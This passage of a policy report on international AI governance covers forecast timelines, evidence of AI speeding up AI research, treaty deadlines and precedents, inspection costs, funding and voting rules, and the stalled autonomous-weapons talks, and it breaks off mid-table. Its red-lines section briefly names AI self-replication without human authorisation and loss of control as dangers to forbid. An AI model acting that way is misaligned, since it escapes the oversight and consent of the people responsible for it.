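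Forecasts for nearer milestones may already be out of date. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

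Individual forecasters also change their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened its forecasts slightly again. If a government chose a regime to fit one forecast, the regime might not fit the updated forecast a year later.

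### Evidence of acceleration

The spring forecasts predate METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

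To see how this could affect the timing test, suppose a capability would have taken four years to reach at the old pace. At twice that pace it would take two years, slightly less than the Montreal Protocol needed. But METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so the four years could become anything from 3.6 to 1.4 years. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4 times the old pace, which leaves 2.9 years.

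Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Some forecasters had probably allowed for acceleration already, so halving the time to their predicted dates would count it twice.

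The finding is too uncertain to show when any particular danger will arise, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI might also help engineers build verification systems sooner, but it will probably do little to make legislatures ratify treaties faster.

### Three strategies under different timelines

In 2024, AI governance researchers compared three broad strategies under different assumptions about time. "Cooperative development" uses national and international regulation to favour trustworthy developers, and resembles licensing linked by common standards. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or an alliance takes over its leading laboratories and tries to outpace its rivals. A "global moratorium" slows or stops development above a certain capability.

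The researchers varied the time until AI could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, from about three years to more than 30. They also varied how hard alignment would turn out to be, from cases where today's methods are enough to cases where no method works. They then judged which of the three strategies each combination favoured, assuming the reader had no prior preference among them. The table simplifies their results.

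| Time until AI can replace remote workers | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with unusually strong safeguards | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Probably cooperative development |

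On these results, the choice depends heavily on whose forecast is right. If Patel's is, the world is in the top row, and ordinary regulation will not be enough. The institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 would put it in the bottom row, where a moratorium would give up many benefits for little reason.

The researchers set the table's boundaries by judgement, without data or a model. They also assumed that all three strategies are feasible in principle, although they thought cooperative development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. This assumption matters most in the top row, where the table favours a moratorium when time is extremely short, because governments then have the least chance of negotiating one. A treaty-based moratorium therefore fails the timing test in the cases where the table recommends it, unless governments have prepared it beforehand.

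A less fragile result is that starting with cooperative development leaves more options open. Governments that do so can tighten the rules step by step towards a moratorium, or decide later to seek a lead, whereas racing first destroys much of the trust they would need to cooperate afterwards. Nobody knows which row applies, so even people who expect to need something stricter have good reason to start with regulation and build verification at the same time.

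### What makes a deadline work

Campaigners have tried to speed governments up by setting a deadline. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 by the non-profit groups CeSIA and The Future Society, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on specific things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. It endorses no particular list, but its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed.

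With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement. The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from over twenty. Participants kept naming the same six dangers:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

But the largest powers disagree about whether to have global rules. At a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

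The campaign also planned for less than its main demand. It hoped that by the end of 2026 the UN would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing states would issue a statement launching them. If talks began in December 2026 and moved at the Montreal Protocol's pace, they would produce binding rules in January 2029.

The date was not absurd, however, because it gave governments 15 months, and the mine ban took only 14 from Canada's first public challenge to the signing ceremony. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites that treaty as proof that middle powers can create binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. But Canada's foreign minister set the mine-ban deadline and invited other governments to Ottawa to sign, so staying away was a visible choice. No government has issued a comparable invitation for 31 December 2026, and none will suffer for ignoring the date.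 Guterres's request has the same weakness, because he leaves office at the end of the year and member states had not chosen his successor when he made the request.

A legal deadline has more force because it takes effect even if lawmakers do nothing. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards were clearly going to be late and many national authorities were not in place. Under the European Commission's solution, described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, they would start 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

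Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and kept the two latest dates as fixed dates. They had to hurry because the original duties would otherwise have applied in August. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, had noted that the Commission could have proposed the delay separately and perhaps had it approved within a couple of months. By bundling it with other changes, the Commission put lawmakers under pressure to agree on everything by the same date. The Council of the EU's June 2026 statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that they gave the delay the utmost priority. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline and about eight months after the proposal, whereas the AI Act itself had taken more than three years.

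So the deadline did speed up an agreement to delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by the missing standards and authorities and the cost of complying without them. Some telecommunications companies wanted even more time, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Both sides had a point, since companies can hardly follow unwritten standards, yet each postponement leaves people without the promised protection. An AI treaty that set a start date before inspectors had working equipment would face the same problem.

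The postponement did not help frontier developers, because, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, the duties for general-purpose models still apply. The same law banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from December 2026. Lawmakers could introduce that ban within months while delaying the high-risk duties by more than a year, because a narrow prohibition depends much less on new standards. This difference favours red lines over comprehensive regulation when time is short.

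Deadlines can also weaken an agreement by pushing negotiators towards terms that everyone will accept quickly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases. But it also required regular reviews, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase the gases out. A quick, weak AI agreement might be worth having if it came with a similar way to tighten it. Without one, governments could cite the weak agreement for years as a reason to do nothing more.

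Countries can miss a treaty's deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their stockpiles by 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but the United States finished only in 2023. Inspectors could monitor the remaining weapons in the meantime. But if a country were 16 years late in stopping a forbidden AI project, it would already have built what the treaty was meant to prevent.

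### Ways to buy time

Governments can agree on interim measures while they negotiate something permanent. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they discussed a ban. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A joint pause in the largest AI training runs could start just as quickly, but it would be just as easy to abandon and harder to check.

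Writing a treaty's text before a crisis shortens negotiations when political support suddenly appears. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents. It entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject, which gave the drafters a starting point. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, after nearly five years of talks and a Western draft from the previous year. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

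A convention on reporting AI incidents seems best suited to this approach. It would need little verification equipment, and governments have shown interest in sharing such reports since the summer. At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November, Guterres said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Drafts of stricter agreements exist too, including MIRI's, but any draft with a compute limit needs regular updating, or governments in a hurry may adopt an obsolete limit.

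A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless governments renew it, can make a strict regime easier to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. A similar clause could reassure people who fear that a halt would never end, but it would also let opponents end the halt by blocking renewal. A legislature can pass a reporting rule again if it expires by accident, but a halt would have to expire in steps to avoid a sudden jump in capability.

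With triggered commitments, governments agree now that certain limits will apply if AI reaches a specified capability. This lets them finish negotiating and ratifying before the danger arrives. A government gives up nothing on the day it signs, and it does not yet know which country's developers will reach the trigger first. Companies already have rules of this kind, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

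Deciding when AI has reached the trigger is difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If evaluators with access to private data cannot be sure, rival governments with less information and more at stake will find it much harder to agree on whether AI has reached the trigger.

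A trigger therefore has to come well before the capability that governments fear. Suppose evaluators need two months to test a model, governments two more to settle disputes over the result, and developers another two to apply the limits. The trigger must come at least six months before that capability. If progress becomes twice as fast, a trigger set six months ahead at the old pace leaves only three months, and the limits arrive three months late. Negotiators could choose an earlier trigger, or let an independent body order a short pause on plausible evidence while it investigates. Either choice would cause more false alarms, but a needless pause of a few weeks does far less harm than limits that come too late.

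## Money, staff and technical capacity

A body that can order a pause based on plausible evidence needs staff who can tell false alarms from real ones, and governments employ very few people who can do this.

Voluntary testing uses the fewest resources, since it needs only evaluators and enough computing power for their tests. Licensing adds lawyers and case managers, because a developer that is refused approval may go to court. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), for example, lists openings on the EU's enforcement team for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology posts include work on protecting model weights, biological risks and chip supply chains.

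Chip controls depend on customs officers, export investigators and intelligence about smugglers. A treaty with inspections needs inspectors, secure places to test models and diplomats to settle disputes. A halt needs all of these in larger numbers, because it covers smaller sites and the work of researchers too. Deterrence by sabotage requires few civil servants but a lot of espionage and hacking, which governments fund mostly from secret budgets.

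A joint project costs by far the most because it has to buy its own computing power. Matching Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would cost about $40 billion a year, nearly 80 times the regular budget of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

### What the existing bodies have

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Over 100 technical staff |
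| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $11 million | Enough money for about 55 people at $200,000 each |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its launch | Over 140, about half of them in the two units enforcing the AI Act |
| IAEA | €442.1 million regular, €759 million in all | About 2,500 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Roughly €80 million | About 500 |

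The UK's AI Security Institute also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million, without specifying over how many years.

CAISI has much less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress gave it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's own figure is $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million in the 2027 financial year while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than half. That $28 million would still be only a third of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates CAISI needs for the tasks the government has already given it.

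The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), but that total overstates its enforcement capacity because many of them promote AI rather than enforce rules on it. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two enforcement units at 71 people. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

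At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends CAISI's yearly budget in about two and a half hours, and the $84 million in less than a day. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of a developer's money buys chips and a regulator does not have to train frontier models to test them. But it shows that governments could afford good evaluators for a handful of laboratories, though inspecting data centres around the world is a bigger job.

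### The cost of inspecting large data centres

Nobody has run an AI inspectorate, so the IAEA is the nearest guide to what one would cost. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. If 40% of this pays for verification, spread over 14,000 days, each day an inspector spends on site costs about €12,600, including the laboratories, cameras and analysts that support the visit.

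The yearly cost of AI inspections is then:

cost = sites × visits per site × inspectors per visit × days per visit × cost per inspector-day

Suppose the treaty covers 500 data centres, and six inspectors visit each one four times a year for five days:

500 × 4 × 6 × 5 × €12,600 = €756 million

That is 60,000 inspector-days, more than four times the IAEA's. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year on site, the treaty needs 600 inspectors.

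The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | Yearly cost | High value | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 200 | €302 million | 5,000 | €7.6 billion |
| Visits per site | 2 | €378 million | 12 | €2.3 billion |
| Inspectors per visit | 4 | €504 million | 10 | €1.3 billion |
| Cost per inspector-day | €9,500 | €570 million | €31,600 | €1.9 billion |

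The highest cost per day assumes that the IAEA spends its whole regular budget on verification, which it doesn't. A rough comparison with chemical inspections suggests that the original estimate is, if anything, too high. One visit in the example costs €378,000. Even if the OPCW spent its entire present budget on the roughly 240 industrial site inspections it planned each year before the pandemic, each would cost about €330,000.

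The result depends mainly on the number of sites. This is the most uncertain of the four assumptions, because it depends on how small a data centre negotiators decide the treaty should cover. If a tenth of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 100, a size that would matter under a halt but not under most treaties, that would add 15,000 sites. Sending two inspectors to each of them for one day a year would cost another €378 million, half as much again as the original programme.

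The number of visits is a secondary priority. Moving from quarterly to monthly visits would cost about €1.5 billion more a year, and that money might do more good if spent on finding hidden sites.

Still, €756 million is only about eight days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. If governments wanted a treaty, the cost of inspectors would not be a good reason to reject it.

### Costs that fall outside the inspection budget

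Other costs of a treaty are larger. If the world's stock of AI chips were 15 million H100s and inspectors needed a $1,000 monitoring device for each, the devices would cost $15 billion. Replacing all the chips with secure ones, at $30,000 each, would cost $450 billion. Fitting only new chips with devices would cost less but leave the old ones unmonitored.

Interrupting a data centre's work also costs money. If inspectors find something odd and order a data centre with 100,000 chips to stop for a week, the owner loses about $34 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The owner will want compensation if the cause was harmless, such as inefficient code. Unless the treaty specifies who pays for false alarms, inspectors have a reason to avoid ordering a stop.

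Developers also lose revenue when a rule delays or forbids a model. This loss doesn't appear in any public budget, but companies and their investors will count it when they lobby. If a pause left a tenth of Anthropic's capacity idle for three months, the company would waste about $1 billion, slightly more than a year of inspections would cost in the example. Under a halt, the lost revenue and the lost benefits of better AI would far exceed everything governments spent on enforcement.

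### Shortages that money cannot fix quickly

The first bottleneck is a shortage of skilled evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent experts qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own small team. It also cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows, which would bring the two enforcement units to 111.

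Hiring rules make it harder for governments to recruit technical staff. The new EU posts are open only to EU citizens, start with a one-year contract and last at most six years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still had no safety unit head or lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. The UK's AI Security Institute is more flexible, but candidates for one job it advertised, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), need security clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The same advert puts most of the institute's offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much.

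Higher public salaries would help, but at first they would mostly move existing evaluators between employers. One of the EU AI Office's early safety specialists, for example, was an evaluator who came from the UK's institute. The American order requiring frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December adds to the competition for evaluators. Training new ones takes years, partly because they learn the work best on models that few people are allowed to use.

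Access to those models is a legal problem more than a financial one. The UK's institute tests models before release because companies agree to it, and they could withdraw that agreement. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the EU's cybersecurity agency depended on the company's offer of access. The AI Act now makes access compulsory for models on the European market. A legislature can therefore secure access with one law, but only from developers its laws can reach.

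Verification equipment takes longest to arrive, and extra funding can shorten only part of the wait for tamper-resistant meters. But some research gaps would be cheap to fill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Inspectors need that error rate before anyone can fairly punish a country based on an electricity reading. A government could pay for such a study now, whichever control regime it prefers.

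A testing body also needs stable leadership and the freedom to publish, and the American centre is a cautionary example. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The centre, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

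A firmer legal basis might solve that problem, but more money would not, because an evaluation that stays secret cannot reassure other governments. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Who should pay

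Member states usually fund international inspectorates through contributions, and an inspectorate can run short of money when they don't pay. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general warned that the agency could pay for operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Unpaid contributions had already reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. One proposal, discussed in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, is to enlarge the agency's reserve fund.

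An AI inspectorate's largest contributors would probably be the United States and China, which also have the most data centres to inspect. Either could weaken inspections by paying late, without openly breaking the treaty.

Licence fees avoid this by charging the developers. A national regulator that cost €300 million a year could collect €60 million from each of five laboratories, a sum they would barely notice. In the US, company fees already cover about two-thirds of the drug regulator's costs for human medicines. But a regulator funded this way may come to see developers as customers, and losing one of the five would cut its income by a fifth. The law should therefore fix the fee in advance and charge it whether or not the regulator approves the model. Capping the fee as a share of profit could exempt an AI developer that was losing billions on ever larger models. The EU caps the fees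 it charges very large online platforms at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

A levy on chips would be easier to collect because so few companies make them. If the world spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a levy of 0.3% would raise $900 million, enough for the inspections in the example. No single developer could threaten to withhold the money, but the countries where the chip companies are based could hold it back unless it went straight into an international account. The levy would also give the inspectorate an interest in rising chip sales, and its income would fall under a halt that capped chip production, just when it had the most to inspect.

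For a treaty, a levy backed by a reserve of at least a year's spending looks like the best of these options, with state contributions to fill the gap if sales fall. A national licensing body could manage on fixed fees.

Gifts from developers are the worst way to fund a regulator, and they are already part of related work. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab studies biological threats and does not license anyone, so the arrangement may be harmless. The same arrangement would be much more worrying at the AI Security Institute, because a tester that depends on free use of a company's models cannot easily risk offending that company.

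### States without evaluators of their own

For poorer countries, membership fees are a smaller obstacle than building a national team of evaluators. On the UN's scale, the poorest members pay 0.001% of the budget, which would be €7,560 a year towards the inspections in the example. Twenty evaluators at the bottom of the British pay range would cost £1.3 million a year, excluding computing power, and many countries could not find twenty qualified people who wanted the job. A government without such a team can vote on an inspection report but has to rely on another country to interpret it.

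*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists unequal governance capacity among the obstacles to international cooperation. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on building capacity in AI, and the Secretary-General has reported on voluntary ways to fund it. But donors tend to fund what serves their own interests, and a country whose experts all trained in Washington or Beijing may not gain an independent view. Pooling staff seems more promising. If ten governments each paid for two evaluators, they would have a team of twenty that no major power controlled, though they would still have to stop AI companies from hiring its members away.

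Countries with no large data centres could also have lighter duties. The IAEA has a similar arrangement for states with very little nuclear material, but the original terms gave inspectors so little access that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that still use them. An AI treaty could spare countries without large data centres most of the paperwork but keep the right to visit. Without that right, these countries would be an obvious place to hide a data centre.

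## Who belongs and how decisions are made

Inspectors can visit a country only if its government has joined the agreement, which is a good reason to open membership to every country. But each extra member can slow decisions, and under a consensus rule any member can block them.

### Membership and voting

LawAI notes that clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster than larger bodies because their members already agree on a lot. However, a universal body's rules reach more countries, and a government that helped to write a rule has less excuse for ignoring it.

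In diplomacy, consensus normally means that nobody formally objects. Suppose each government is 99% likely to accept a given text, whatever the others do. The chance that all n accept it is 0.99^n, which is 98% for two governments, 82% for 20 and 28% for 128. Real governments tend to object in groups, which improves the odds a little. But 99% is far too optimistic for the countries that a rule would restrict most.

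Majority voting removes the veto, but an outvoted government can leave or refuse to join. This is a bigger problem for frontier AI than for most subjects because few countries can build it. A vote of 190 to 2 to limit training runs would achieve very little if the two opponents were the United States and China.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone has a useful compromise. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds of those voting agree, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The new limit binds all members, including those that voted against it. An AI treaty could similarly require the support of two-thirds of all members and most of the countries with large data centres.

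### Fixed rules or adjustable ones

Changing a number in a treaty usually means ratifying an amendment. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier examples, developers will need only a ninth as much by the time an amendment that takes two years is in force. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments instead take effect six months after members receive formal notice. After six months, developers would still need 58% of the original compute.

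A technical body could move faster still, but governments would be giving experts power over some of their most valuable companies. MIRI's draft treaty therefore lets an official change the limits for only 30 days. Another option is to let a new threshold stand unless members vote it down. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treats rulings in trade disputes similarly: a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But WTO members needed consensus to appoint appeal judges, and the United States blocked appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. Negotiators who remove a veto from one decision should therefore check whether members can still veto others.

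Governments must also choose between founding a new body and using an existing one. LawAI observes that they increasingly extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations. Using an existing organisation saves years of setting up, but governments inherit its members and voting rules.

### Seven models of institution

In a 2023 review for LawAI, Maas and Villalobos sort international institutions into seven models by function. The table matches each model to an AI governance task and to the members it would need.

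| Model | Example outside AI | Task for AI | Who has to belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Establish what models can do and how fast they are improving | Experts from many countries |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, UN climate conferences | Agree on red lines | As many governments as possible |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Align national licensing rules | Countries with large AI markets |
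| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Inspect data centres | The United States, China and any country that could host a large data centre |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Share warnings and coordinate shutdowns | Countries with frontier developers first |
| International joint research | CERN | Study safety, or build frontier AI jointly | Countries that pay for it |
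| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Give poorer countries access to AI | Donors and recipients |

Voluntary commitments need little more than the first two models. A treaty with inspections also needs enforcement and emergency response, and a joint project adds research and benefit sharing.

These tasks call for different voting rules. Scientists can publish their disagreements, so a scientific panel needs no veto. An emergency body may have only hours to act, so it cannot wait for a conference. Giving one large AI organisation a single voting rule for everything would therefore be a mistake.

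Giving one agency several tasks can still help. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it, so countries get something in return for letting inspectors in. An AI agency could offer access to models in the same way, although it might then hesitate to accuse a member whose support it needed.

Copying a successful institution such as the IPCC may also be harder than it looks. LawAI cites Roberts's objection that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. Climate scientists also had plentiful data, whereas companies hold much of the best evidence about AI.

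### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running attempt to regulate AI by treaty is under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering one type of weapon, and its parties decide by consensus. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Thirteen years later they still had not opened treaty negotiations.

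The parties did have a draft to work from. In 2023 they told an expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the group's Dutch chair produced a text that was revised at each session. Forty-two countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. A year later, over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

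On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to advance to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine countries abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027.
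- Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days of negotiations spread over 2027 and 2028.
- The UK, France and Germany would negotiate an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.
- The United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

The last two positions come from The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had not announced a position but had resisted binding rules before. China and Iran were willing to consider a new protocol, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

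Russia began by seeking limits on observers, above all the European Union. It wanted them to speak only at the end of the day and any country to be able to cut them off. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda because of this dispute. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, points out that many other forums could have settled it by majority vote. The CCW could not, and on Monday Russia blocked the conference agenda too.

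By midweek, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. A two-thirds vote of all 128 parties would have required 86 votes. Because decisions required consensus, the majority had to keep weakening its proposal instead. The table follows Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

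| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
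| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that the Americans were looking for an agreed text while Russia was filibustering.

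The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and only then will governments decide whether it is binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant achievement (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The mandate has changed little since 2023, when it called for "elements of an instrument" rather than "an instrument".

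UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline only for starting negotiations. Governments have missed the deadline under either account. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in 2003 and took three years to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted at the end of 2028 would become binding at the end of 2031.

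The argument for consensus is that it produces rules accepted by the countries that matter most. In 1995 CCW members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol. But few armed forces badly wanted blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are already in use, and the countries that invest most in them have the most to lose from a ban.

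### Leaving the forum

The CCW had reached a similar impasse over landmines. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them, and Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately. At the final talks in Oslo, decisions could be made by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty banning the mines.

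Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the treaty made the weapon disreputable even among states that never joined. But it did not stop Russia from laying mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion.

Some supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty want to try this approach again. Løvold reports that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged governments to prepare a parallel process. A Human Rights Watch adviser who worked on earlier weapons bans told the Guardian that 15 months is enough to negotiate a treaty. Supporters could also take an existing draft to the UN General Assembly, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. The Assembly adopted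 that text a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

A treaty without the major powers looks promising for autonomous weapons but poor for limits on frontier training. The mine ban did a lot of good without those powers because many ordinary countries had mines to give up, whereas very few have frontier AI developers. Countries other than the United States and China could still agree to forbid certain uses of AI.

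### The UN bodies and China's alternative

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a yearly meeting open to all 193 UN members, and companies and researchers also take part. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

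Neither body covers military AI, and neither can set a compute threshold, demand a company's test results or inspect a data centre. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the panel because the Assembly decided by majority vote, but the panel cannot make American companies share their data. September's Call for Control, which neither the United States nor China signed, proposed building on both bodies.

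In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Any sovereign state could join, whatever its political values, and the organisation would focus on helping poorer countries obtain and use AI.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored each one's emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, then calculated:

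orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows five of their cases.

| Institution or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Machinery, out of 5 |
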